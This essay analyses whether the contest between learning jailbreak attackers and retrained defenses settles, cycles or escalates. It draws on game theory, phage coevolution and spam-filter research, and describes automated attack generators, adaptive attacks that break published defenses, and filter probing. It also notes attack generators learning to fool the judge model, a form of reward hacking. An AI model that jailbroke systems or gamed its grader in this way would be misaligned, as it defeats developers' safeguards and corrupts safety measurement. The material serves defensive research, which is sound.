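# Do defenses against jailbreak attackers that learn settle down or cycle forever?

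## The contest, and three ways it can go

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, and some of what they learn would be useful to someone who wants to write malware or make a virus spread more easily. Developers therefore add refusal training. They show the model example conversations in which an assistant turns down a harmful request, then reward the model in further practice for declining or for giving a harmless partial answer. The trained model has a strong tendency to refuse, but there are exceptions, and nobody has a complete list of them. A user who rewords a request, sets it inside fiction or asks indirectly will sometimes get an answer that a plain question would not.

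Some jailbreaks work only once, on one question, but a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests of a given kind. Davies concentrates on universal jailbreaks in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, because they let a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. An attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, to try to make the model act against that user. Developers train against both in much the same way, and some of the best recent evidence on the course of such training comes from prompt injection.

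People found the first jailbreaks by hand, and many still do. An attack generator is a program, usually itself a language model, that writes jailbreaks and improves from feedback. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built for both kinds of attack. Like a human tester, it drafts an attack, sends it to the target, reads the reply, edits the draft and tries again. For jailbreaks, a grading program scores the target's final reply by how close it comes to the most harmful answer possible, and training shifts the attack generator toward attacks that score highly. The defender is the model or filter under attack, together with whoever retrains it. Adversarial training means retraining the defender on attacks found against it.

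Together these form a loop. The attack generator produces attacks, the developer collects the ones that succeed, the defender trains on them, and the attack generator has to find new ones once the old ones fail. The loop has run for years at human speed. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes attackers finding a method, developers patching it and attackers finding another, with the developers mostly reacting. It notes that even bloggers have had the means to keep producing working jailbreaks. Automation shortens the rounds. In self-play there are almost no separate rounds, because attacker and defender train at the same time, each on the other's latest behavior. The older practice was to train defenders on fixed collections of attack prompts, which left them brittle against attacks outside those collections. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives that brittleness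 as the reason for wanting an attacker that keeps discovering new strategies.

The question of whether a loop of this kind settles, cycles or escalates without end arose with spam filters and malware detectors long before chatbots existed. A spam filter also learns from examples to reject some inputs. Spammers rewrite their messages until they pass, and the operator retrains the filter on the ones that got through. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), covers attacks on spam and malware classifiers and attacks on language models in a single taxonomy. It warns that defenses across the field tend to be justified by having worked so far, without the kind of proof that backs much of modern cryptography. Filters also have decades of records, which language models lack. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a filter returns a label, spam or not spam, while a language model writes an answer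 that may be only partly harmful, so an attack's success is harder to score. Ordinary mail and software also change over time for innocent reasons. This change in the data a classifier sees, called concept drift, can make a filter less accurate even without an adversary, so the historical record is harder to interpret.

### A game with two disguises

Game theory has exact terms for contests in which each side's best move depends on the other's, and an invented example can define them. Suppose an attacker has two ways of disguising a harmful request, A and B. The defender can block only one, because blocking both would refuse too many harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. The table shows the share of attacks that succeed.

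| | Defender blocks A | Defender blocks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker uses A** | 10% | 90% |
| **Attacker uses B** | 60% | 10% |

The attacker wants the number high and the defender wants it low. One side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so this is a zero-sum game.

A best response is the move that does best against the opponent's current move. Suppose the attacker starts with A, which is unblocked and succeeds 90% of the time. The defender's best response is to block A, which cuts the success rate to 10%. The attacker's best response is then to switch to B, which succeeds 60% of the time. The defender blocks B, and the rate drops to 10% again. The attacker returns to A, which is no longer blocked, and the rate goes back to 90%. When the defender blocks A again, both sides are back where they were four moves earlier. If each keeps making its best response, the cycle will repeat forever.

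A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own alone. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in every cell one side would gain by changing its move. The game does have an equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies, which choose among several moves at random with fixed probabilities. For example, the defender might check a random share of incoming messages for disguise A and the rest for disguise B.

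Call the defender's probability of blocking A *q*. Disguise A then succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.8*q*, and disguise B with probability 0.1 + 0.5*q*. The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the defender should make the larger one as small as possible. Raising *q* pushes A's rate down and B's rate up, and the best the defender can do is to stop where they meet:

0.9 − 0.8*q* = 0.1 + 0.5*q*, so *q* = 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.62.

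At that point either disguise succeeds about 41% of the time. The same reasoning gives the attacker's mix. If the attacker uses A with probability *p*, the success rate is 0.6 − 0.5*p* when the defender blocks A and 0.1 + 0.8*p* when the defender blocks B. These are equal at *p* = 0.5/1.3 ≈ 0.38, where the rate is again about 41%. The attacker therefore uses the stronger disguise less often than the weaker one, because the defender blocks it more often.

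The contest can settle and still leave the defender unsafe. At the resting point, 41% of attacks succeed, round after round, with both sides playing perfectly. The defender can't do better under these rules. Always blocking A would let B through 60% of the time, and always blocking B would let A through 90% of the time. Cutting a blocked disguise's success rate from 10% to 1% would lower the rate at the resting point only to about 36%, since most successful attacks use whichever disguise the defender isn't blocking. A defender that could block both would reduce the original 41% to 10%.

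The equilibrium is also a weak resting point. A and B earn the attacker the same there, so the attacker's only reason to choose 38% is that the defender could exploit any other mix. Two programs that keep adjusting to each other's latest moves may circle such a point without ever reaching it.

### Settling, cycling and escalation

A contest settles when both sides' strategies and the attack success rate stop changing much from round to round. It cycles when the sides return to earlier strategies, so that attacks once defeated work again. It escalates when both sides keep changing but old attacks stay defeated.

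Cycles can be longer and harder to spot than the one between two disguises. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated robots that hunt and flee, and they explain how a loop of four strategies arises. Predators start with strategy W, which beats the prey's strategy X. The prey switch to Y, which beats W. The predators then switch to Z, which beats Y but loses to X, which the prey abandoned earlier. So the prey return to X, and the predators return to W. Each switch helped against the current opponent, but after four switches both sides are back where they started. Simione and Nolfi report that this is the most common outcome of such experiments. They showed that it can be avoided, at least for robots, by regularly discarding changes that helped against the current opponents but hurt against a group of opponents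 held in reserve.

"Settled" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the strategies, the attack success rate or the resources a successful attack takes, and one of these can settle while another doesn't. In the disguise game, suppose the defender publishes the attack success rate after each retraining. The published rate will be 10% every time, so it has settled even though the strategies keep cycling. The periods when attacks succeed 60% or 90% of the time all fall between measurements.

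Jailbreaks can take longer even while their success rate stays the same. Davies describes testers who broke every system they tried, though over six months the time needed to jailbreak some of the models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Judged by success rate, the contest had settled in the attacker's favor. But the defenders had made jailbreaking those models take about forty times longer, which would put off a casual user and make little difference to a well-funded group.

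The attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt works, and the gap between the two is large. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that success rates for prompt injection were declining, but that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. If attempts were independent, an attack that worked only 7% of the time would succeed at least once in ten tries in about half of all cases. A defender could therefore cut the success rate per attempt to a figure that looks reassuring while barely reducing a persistent attacker's chance of success.

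### Playing each round against the others

Scoring attackers only against defenders from the same round doesn't distinguish the three outcomes. If the scores stay flat, both sides may have stopped improving, be improving at the same speed, or be going in circles. The cross-time test avoids this problem by playing attackers from each round against defenders from earlier and later rounds. It requires saved copies of both sides and produces a table of scores.

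Here are two such tables with invented numbers. Each entry is the share of attacks that succeed. In each round the attacker moves first, then the defender retrains. The first table shows escalation.

| | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | Defender after round 3 | Defender after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker from round 1** | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Attacker from round 2** | 60% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
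| **Attacker from round 3** | 75% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| **Attacker from round 4** | 85% | 75% | 60% | 10% |

The second shows cycling. Its numbers come directly from the disguise game, in which the attacker alternates between A and B and the defender blocks each in turn.

| | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | Defender after round 3 | Defender after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker from round 1** | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
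| **Attacker from round 2** | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| **Attacker from round 3** | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| **Attacker from round 4** | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

Escalation and cycling look identical on the table's diagonal, where attacker and defender come from the same round and the attacker succeeds 10% of the time in all four rounds. They differ off the diagonal. Under escalation, the round-1 attacker never recovers against later defenders, and later attackers do better and better against the round-1 defender. Under cycling, the round-1 attacker fails against the defender that trained on it, then succeeds 90% of the time against the next one, which no longer defends against it. If the contest had settled, every entry in the table would be the same, 41% in the disguise game.

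The test comes from biology, where researchers call it a time-shift experiment. Bacteria and the viruses that infect them, known as phages, survive freezing, so a laboratory can thaw old viruses and test them against newer bacteria. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, collected leaves from eight horse chestnut trees in an English park on four dates between June and September, then exposed 768 bacterial samples from September to viruses from all four dates. The September bacteria resisted past viruses better than current ones, and it made no difference how far back the viruses came from, which is the pattern of escalation. Earlier work on bacteria and viruses from horse chestnuts had tested the viruses' side and found a pattern closer to cycling, in which viruses did best against bacteria from the recent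 past and worse against bacteria from four months before. The two sides of one contest can therefore show different patterns, so it helps to read a table of jailbreak results both along its rows and down its columns.

How long the contest runs also matters. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reviews laboratory experiments in which all three outcomes occur. In early work with *E. coli*, the contest stopped after about one exchange, because the bacteria altered the surface molecule that the virus attaches to and the virus did not adapt. With another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the two sides escalated for some 250 bacterial generations. Escalation then slowed and gave way to lasting oscillation, because broad resistance and broad infectiousness had both begun to reduce fitness. A later review, *Factors Affecting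 Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, finds the same tendency more widely, with arms races in short experiments often turning into fluctuation over longer periods. If that carries over to language models, a cross-time table covering a handful of rounds is biased toward escalation. The loss of fitness has a counterpart too, since a model that learns to resist ever more kinds of attack may over-refuse harmless requests.

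Researchers who evolve programs against each other have used versions of the test since the 1990s. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes the fullest version, the "master tournament", which plays the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of every generation. OpenAI has since run a cross-time comparison on an attack generator. In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) want to score every jailbreak strategy against every defense. They point out that the number of pairings is the product of the two population sizes and that each pairing takes a call to a language model. Four rounds make 16 pairings and forty make 1,600, before any repetition to average out chance.

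The test is also limited because every opponent in the table comes from inside the contest. Simione and Nolfi distinguish progress against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents. They cite robots that trained against a growing archive of old rivals and got steadily better at beating it, yet ended up less effective than robots that had trained without it. A defender could likewise pass a cross-time test and still lose to an attacker that had taken no part in the training.

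### Scores that mislead

The most common error is to treat a falling success rate on a fixed set of attacks as progress. If a developer builds a test while every attacker is using disguise A, blocking A might cut the success rate on the test to 10% and keep it there, even as attackers who have switched to disguise B succeed 60% of the time. Raj and Deb observe that most safety evaluations still have this form, with a fixed set of prompts run once against a fixed model. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its attack generator, states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they score too well for the tests to distinguish good defenses from better ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time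 against most of the defenses, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

An attacker that learns does not help if it has stopped exploring. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, an account of earlier work, reported that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce novel ones that do not work. In preliminary runs by Wallace and colleagues against a single defender, the attack generator often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, and they had to train it against many defenders at once to keep its attacks varied. On the training curves, a collapse can look exactly like settling, because the defender masters the only class of attack it sees, the success rate falls and stays down, and neither side's strategy changes any more. A cross-time table will not expose the collapse either, because its later rows all contain the same collapsed attacker.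 Exposing it takes a new attacker trained from scratch against the final defender, or a group of people with plenty of time to attack it.

The remaining weak point is the judge, the program that decides whether an attack worked. Developers use language models as judges because nobody can read millions of replies, but these models make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful. A defender that never fails will then show a 2% attack success rate however many rounds are run, and the contest will appear to have settled just short of safety. The lower the true rate, the larger the share of recorded successes that are judging errors. When Wallace and colleagues reran a set of human-written prompt injections against OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the scoring recorded one success, and a human check showed it was a grading error.

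Training on a judge's grades also pushes an attack generator to exploit the judge's errors, because fooling the judge earns as much reward as fooling the defender. One easy way to do this is to put the harmful material into the request and ask the model only to translate it, which can earn a high grade for an answer that tells the user nothing new. Wallace and colleagues discard such attacks.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) address a different mistake in *ACEA*, a platform for matching attackers against defenses. A judge often cannot tell a real leak of confidential data from a plausible invention, so they plant made-up secrets in the target model and check whether those exact secrets come out. They also found that a correct verdict can credit the wrong party. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal defense earned a perfect score because the model behind it refused all thirty attacks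 unaided. They therefore report separately the share of rounds in which the defense itself stopped the attack, which was zero for that run.

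## Theory from spam filtering: when a resting point exists

Disguising a message takes work, and an advertisement that avoids the word "free" or carries a paragraph of unrelated text sells less. A stricter filter blocks more legitimate mail, which hurts its operator. With drawbacks on both sides, the contest can settle at a point where further disguise would do the spammer more harm than good, and further strictness would do the same to the operator. The game with two disguises had no such drawback for the attacker, who could switch from A to B without penalty. From 2004 on, computer scientists included these drawbacks in a series of games between spammers and filters, and the later games mostly dropped assumptions that the earlier ones had needed.

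### A spammer who pays for every change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) is the first paper in the series. Its filter uses naive Bayes, the standard method for spam at the time. The filter scores each word by the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Scores are therefore positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold.

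The spammer may alter spam but not other people's mail. Call the original message *x*, the disguised one *x′*, and the total cost of the changes *W*(*x*, *x′*). In the experiments a delivered spam message was worth 20 units, so the spammer's utility was the average, over all spam, of

(20 if the filter passes *x′*, otherwise 0) − *W*(*x*, *x′*).

The operator's utility was the average value of the filter's verdicts. A correct verdict scored 1, a missed spam message scored -1, and a blocked legitimate message scored -10, -100 or -1,000, depending on the run. The general model also subtracts an amount for measuring each feature of a message, but for email that amount is close to zero.

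The spammer finds the best disguise by calculating how far the message's total is above the threshold, then looking for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap. Suppose the gap is 5 and three changes are available: one lowers the total by 4 at a cost of 3, another by 3 at a cost of 2, and the last by 2 at a cost of 1. No single change is enough, and the cheapest combination that works is the last two, at a total cost of 3. With thousands of words, this becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, but Dalvi and colleagues give a method that gets as close to the best solution as one likes. If even the cheapest disguise costs more than a delivery is worth, the spammer leaves the message alone.

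An operator who knows the spammer's costs can run the same calculation to work out how the spammer would change each message. The filter then needs to correct only the probability that spam looks like *x′*. This becomes the share of spam whose best disguise is *x′*, plus the share that already looked like *x′* if the spammer would leave it unchanged. A message that is padded with innocent words and sits just under the old threshold therefore becomes suspicious, because so much spam would end up there.

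Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the corrected filter missed 93. The corrected filter also blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two messages. Undisguised spam had become so rare that a message resembling it was probably legitimate. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the corrected one missed 164.

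The recovery was remarkable, but the setup favored the operator, who knew exactly how the spammer would choose a disguise, while the spammer planned against the old filter and didn't expect a correction. The test also covered only one exchange. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides continue, the operator's utility alternated between two values and never settled. Their proof that an equilibrium exists covers only a special case, in which every change is either impossible or carries the same penalty for the spammer. Even then, finding the equilibrium requires knowing the exact probability of every message. They left open whether an equilibrium exists in general.

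### Finding the weak points by probing

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) drops the unrealistic assumption that spammers have a copy of the filter. Its spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can send test messages to an account behind the filter. The spammer only needs to find the smallest change that gets the blocked message through, not to learn everything about the filter. If finding that change took an astronomical number of tests, a filter with known flaws might still be safe in practice.

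Lowd and Meek proved that linear filters offer no such safety. A linear filter, such as naive Bayes, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold. If the features can vary continuously, the spammer can measure the weights by adjusting each feature until the verdict flips, and then change only the feature that moves the total furthest relative to the damage it does to the message. If the features are words that are either present or absent, the spammer starts from the message that passes and works back toward the spam, at each step undoing an unnecessary change or replacing two changes with one. When neither is possible, the disguise uses at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes do equal damage. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features, which is too slow to protect the filter.

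Lowd and Meek then attacked two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. A typical run took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list. More than half the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. The method failed to start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because no combination of words from the two starting messages revealed a useful weight. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could avoid this by starting from a different pair.

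The attack works because of the feedback. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a companion paper in which Lowd and Meek found that adding random words to spam failed, and even made the filter more accurate, while attacks that used the filter's responses were very effective. Probing takes effort, which bears on whether a resting point exists, but a spammer can spread that effort over a whole campaign. A hundred thousand tests would be a lot of work to deliver one message, but little per message in a campaign of fifty million. Retraining the filter might force the spammer to probe again, and Lowd and Meek left open how much of what a spammer learns about today's filter would still be useful tomorrow.

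### Sides whose costs are not exact opposites

Many models of this period treated the contast as a zero-sum game, in which the spammer tries to harm the email provider as much as possible. But spammers mostly want money. A provider may lose a great deal when its filter blocks a business email, and no spammer gains from that. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer therefore gave each side its own loss function and asked when such a game has exactly one equilibrium.

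In their game both sides move at once. The operator chooses the weights of a linear filter, and the sender chooses how to alter the messages. Each side's cost has two parts:

cost = sum of losses over all messages + penalty on one's own move.

The loss depends on the score the filter gives each message. The operator's penalty grows with the size of the filter's weights, which discourages fitting the quirks of the training mail. The sender's penalty grows with the distance between the original message and the altered one.

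Brückner and Scheffer stated that exactly one equilibrium exists if four conditions hold. First, the penalties must be strictly convex, meaning that each further step in the same direction adds more to the penalty than the last one did. Second, the losses must be convex and smooth, so that a small change in a score never makes a side's loss jump. Third, each side must have a limited range of moves, and any blend of two permitted moves must also be permitted. This is an idealization, since a message can't half contain a word. Fourth, for any message, a higher spam score must raise one side's loss and lower the other's, though not necessarily by the same amount. Roughly, the first three conditions give each side a single best response that shifts gradually as the other side moves, and the fourth keeps their interests opposed.

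The proof turned out to be wrong. It split a matrix into two well-behaved parts and relied on their sum being well-behaved too, which doesn't follow, as Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) explain in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. They could still prove that at least one equilibrium exists under slightly stronger versions of the first three conditions. To prove that there is only one, they needed further conditions on the losses, the penalties and the weight each side gives to each message.

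This matters because, as Brückner and Scheffer warn, if the operator plays its part of one equilibrium and the sender plays its part of another, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either of them. Similarly, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Zero-sum games avoid this problem because any equilibrium strategy for one side works equally well with any equilibrium strategy for the other. When the costs aren't exact opposites and there are several equilibria, an operator that plays an equilibrium strategy is safe only if the spammer plays its part of the same equilibrium.

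### When the filter goes first

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer say that playing such an equilibrium makes sense only if both sides move at the same time, know each other's costs and act rationally, and if there is only one equilibrium. The assumption of simultaneous moves is hard to accept for a filter in use, because the spammer can test the filter before sending anything.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, changed the order of play so that the operator fixes the filter first and the sender replies with the effective alterations that take the least effort. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. The operator computes the sender's best reply to each possible filter, then picks the filter that does best after that reply. The operator no longer needs to hope that the sender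 has the same equilibrium in mind, because the sender responds to a filter that already exists. But the operator still needs to know how much effort each alteration takes the sender. The calculation is hard in general, and Brückner and Scheffer's practical method finds a solution that small adjustments can't improve, which may not be the best one overall.

They trained several kinds of filter on small samples of old email from four collections and tested them on later mail in the order it arrived, which gave 80 comparisons between each pair of methods. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6, so anticipating a reply clearly helped. This advantage over ordinary filters shrank as the training samples grew. The best Stackelberg filter also did better than a Stackelberg filter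 built for the most harmful possible sender in 48 comparisons and worse in 9, so assuming pure malice usually hurt performance. It did better than the 2009 filter, which assumes simultaneous moves, in only 16 comparisons and worse in 14, so the order of play made little difference.

These tests used real mail from spammers who were responding to other filters. They show that a filter trained this way holds up better over time, but not that a spammer and a filter reach a resting point when they respond to each other.

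A Stackelberg solution is a resting point only as long as the leader keeps its commitment. In the two-disguise game, an operator that had to publish a fixed choice would block A, but once the attacker switched to B, the operator would want to block B instead. An operator that retrains on the attacks it sees is no longer a leader with a fixed filter, and Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer suggest treating this case as a series of separate games with simultaneous moves.

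### A threshold chosen at random

If the filter is fixed, an attacker can learn exactly how far it is safe to go. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) lets the defender choose among filters at random and sets no limit in advance on what the filters look like. The visitor is an attacker with probability *p* and otherwise a normal user. An attacker chooses how aggressively to behave, which brings a reward *r*, and loses *c* if the defender detects the attack. The defender loses what the attacker gains, plus *f* for each false alarm.

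Usually neither side can settle on a single move. If the defender always used the same threshold, the attacker would stay just below it, and the defender would then want to lower it. But the game has a finite number of moves, so by a theorem of John Nash it must have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Dritsoula and colleagues show that in this equilibrium the defender needs only simple filters that flag any behavior worth more than a threshold to an attacker, and it picks the threshold at random.

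As with the two disguises, the probabilities are the ones that leave neither side a reason to prefer one of its moves. Take two neighboring levels of attack. The more aggressive one earns a little more, so the defender must detect it a little more often, by just enough to cancel the gain:

increase in detection probability = increase in reward ÷ *c*.

On the other side, the defender must be indifferent between flagging a given behavior and letting it pass. If attackers show that behavior with frequency *a* and normal users with frequency *n*, flagging it gains *p* × *a* × *c* from caught attackers and loses (1 − *p*) × *n* × *f* in false alarms. Setting the two equal gives

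*a* = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*f* ÷ *c*) × *n*.

Over most of the range they use, attackers show each behavior in fixed proportion to how often normal users show it, and they avoid mild behavior that would earn them little. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker can access a target up to 100 times and earns 1 each time. One visitor in five is an attacker. An attacker loses 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. Each additional access then raises the chance of detection by 1/120, and an attacker is about 4.7 times as likely as a normal user to show any given behavior in the middle of the attackers' range.

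As false alarms do the defender more harm, it raises its threshold and so becomes less strict, and attackers become more aggressive. The contest still has a resting point, but that point gets better for the attacker and worse for the defender.

Dritsoula and colleagues point out that their model doesn't fit an ordinary spam filter, because it lets attackers keep their reward even when the defender catches them. That is reasonable for a malicious app that has already stolen data by the time the store removes it, but a spammer earns nothing from a message that nobody sees. The formulas above depend on caught attackers keeping their reward, but the case for randomizing is broader than this model.

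### What cheaper edits do

An invented example shows how much a resting point can depend on the attacker's costs. Suppose a delivered message is worth 1.0 to the sender, each edit costs 0.3, and the filter forces a minimum number of edits before a message can pass. The table gives the sender's profit on a delivered message, with a second column for edits that cost 0.1.

| Edits the filter forces | Profit at 0.3 per edit | Profit at 0.1 per edit |
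|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 11 | −2.3 | −0.1 |

If each edit costs the sender 0.3, a filter that forces four edits makes the sender spend 1.2 to earn 1.0. The sender stops, and the operator has no new spam to retrain on. This lasts only if the operator keeps requiring four edits. If the operator sees no spam arriving and loosens the filter to three edits to rescue some legitimate mail, the sender makes a profit of 0.1 per message and the spam returns.

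Now suppose a program does the editing and the cost drops to 0.1 per edit. Four edits then cost 0.4, and the sender again makes a profit, of 0.6. The operator can retrain the filter to recognize those four edits, but the sender can buy four different ones for another 0.4. As in the two-disguise game, no combination of a fixed filter and a fixed disguise is now a resting point.

To restore the old resting point, the filter would have to force more edits than the value of a delivery divided by the cost of an edit. The minimum was four edits before and is eleven now, because at ten the sender would break even. If a filter that strict would block too much legitimate mail, the operator can't restore the resting point. An equilibrium in mixed strategies may still exist, but some attacks would keep getting through. With four edits at 0.1 each, sending is worthwhile whenever more than 40% of the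 disguised messages arrive.

In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 simulations, the simulated sender altered spam messages more when the penalty for altering them had less weight. Lowering that weight from 1,024 to 4 raised the average number of words added or deleted per spam message from 1.7 to about 32.

### Where the assumptions give way

In most of these models, the operator knows how much the sender loses with each edit. In practice the operator has to guess, and one who believes the loss is 0.3 when it is really 0.1 will force four edits and wrongly expect the spam to stop. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, found that earlier models had probably overestimated this loss. Those models counted a loss for each word changed and treated words as unrelated. A sender who replaces "money" with "cash", or misspells "clearance", loses almost nothing.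 In their simulated attacks on filters trained on email, allowing such substitutions significantly reduced the sender's loss from evading the filter, and the reduction grew with the number of substitutes for each word.

The assumption that attackers are rational matters less than one might expect in some of the models. Real attackers follow habits and run old scripts, and few calculate an equilibrium. In Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 game, a sender who departs from the equilibrium can leave both sides badly off. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, however, the defender's random thresholds limit its expected loss whatever the attacker does, so an attacker who makes mistakes can't do better than one who plays perfectly. The defender might do even better by exploiting those mistakes.

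But that guarantee covers only the moves in the game, and all the models fix in advance which features a message can have. Li and Vorobeychik show that this causes problems even with ordinary words. Designers usually limit a filter to the most informative words, because a filter that uses too many will fit accidents in its training data. A spammer can then use any of the omitted words without the filter detecting them. When they simulated evasion, the filter needed more words to reach its lowest error rate. Treating interchangeable words as a single feature often helped a great deal on one collection of email, where it beat Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filters. It did relatively poorly on another. A more elaborate Stackelberg filter, which took substitution into account, did better than the alternatives on all three collections they tried. Even so, someone has to know which words are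 interchangeable before training starts.

The defender can add features too. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a network defender that first counted only how often a visitor accessed a valuable server, then also tracked how many of the visitor's other connections failed. The defender's payoff rose while attackers were unaware of the second measurement. Once attackers knew about it and both sides had adjusted, the defender lost most of that gain but was still better off than with one measurement.

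## Why repeated retraining can cycle even when a resting point exists

Proving that a resting point exists doesn't show how to reach it. A developer who retrains a model on last month's jailbreaks is fixing those failures, not searching for a Nash equilibrium. In Dalvi and colleagues' work, the spammer and filter responded to each other in this way and never settled. Later work on learning in games explains why and identifies changes to the training that would help.

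### A weight that keeps changing sign

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes a case simple enough to follow by hand. There is only one classifier at which the contest can settle, and retraining can fail to reach it.

The defender is a linear classifier, like the filters that Lowd and Meek attacked, and labels each input +1 or −1 according to the sign of its weighted total. Training looks for the weights that minimize

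average of max(0, 1 − *y* × total) + (*λ*/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where *y* is the correct label. The first part is zero for an input that lies on the correct side by a margin of at least 1, and it grows steadily for the others. The second part discourages large weights, and *λ* sets how strongly.

The attacker can shift every feature of every input up or down by at most *ε*, the perturbation budget. Each feature has mean *μ* among inputs labeled +1 and −*μ* among inputs labeled −1, and the features are independent given the label. Balcan and colleagues call a feature robust if |*μ*| is greater than *ε*, and non-robust otherwise. A non-robust feature carries information about the label, but the attacker can shift it far enough to make it misleading on average.

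Adversarial training can be modeled as alternating best responses. The attacker finds the most damaging shift against the latest classifier. For a linear classifier, this means moving each feature as far as allowed in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. The defender then finds the best weights for the shifted data, and the attacker starts again.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.3 on inputs labeled +1, the inputs labeled −1 mirror these, and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. If the feature's weight starts positive, the attacker shifts the +1 inputs by −0.5, which moves their mean to −0.2. The feature now points the wrong way in the training data, so retraining makes the weight negative. The best attack is then a shift of +0.5, which moves the mean to 0.8. The feature now strongly predicts the label in the training data, so retraining makes the weight positive again, and the attacker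 returns to −0.5. The cycle repeats because each retrained weight is correct for the attack it was trained on but makes the opposite shift the best next attack.

Balcan and colleagues prove that every non-robust feature behaves this way. A positive weight in one round becomes zero or negative in the next, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive. A weight that reaches zero can return, because in their model the attacker leaves a feature with zero weight alone. The feature's mean then goes back to 0.3, and the next retraining can give it weight again. The squared change in the weights from one round to the next is therefore at least the sum of the squared weights on non-robust features, so the classifier can come to rest only if those weights shrink to zero.

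Balcan and colleagues analyze a case in which one robust feature matches the label with some fixed probability, and many non-robust features each have a mean below half the budget. If the non-robust features have bounded variances, there are enough of them and *λ* is large enough, the weights never converge. Each non-robust feature is weak alone, but together they predict the label better than the robust feature, which is sometimes wrong, so every retraining returns to them.

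Yet the game does have a resting point. Suppose the attacker shifts the example feature by −0.3. The feature's mean becomes zero, so it no longer helps predict the label, and the defender's best weight for it is zero. Shifting the feature then can't change any prediction, so the attacker has no reason to change either. Balcan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists in their game, that every equilibrium gives all non-robust features zero weight, and that all equilibria have the same classifier. Alternating best responses never reach this equilibrium because the attacker always shifts the feature by the full 0.5, not 0.3.

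The defender can find this classifier by a different method. A formula gives the worst attack on any set of weights, so the defender can put the formula into the training objective and choose the weights that perform best against the worst attack on them. The operator in the Stackelberg games reasoned the same way. Balcan and colleagues prove that this method, which they call optimal adversarial training, also gives non-robust features zero weight.

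They compared the two methods on artificial data with one strong feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak features with a mean of 0.01. The attacker's budget was 0.02. Ordinary adversarial training produced a classifier that labeled every unmodified input correctly, but the attacker could make it mislabel every input. The other method was 70% accurate with or without an attack, which matches the accuracy of using the strong feature alone.

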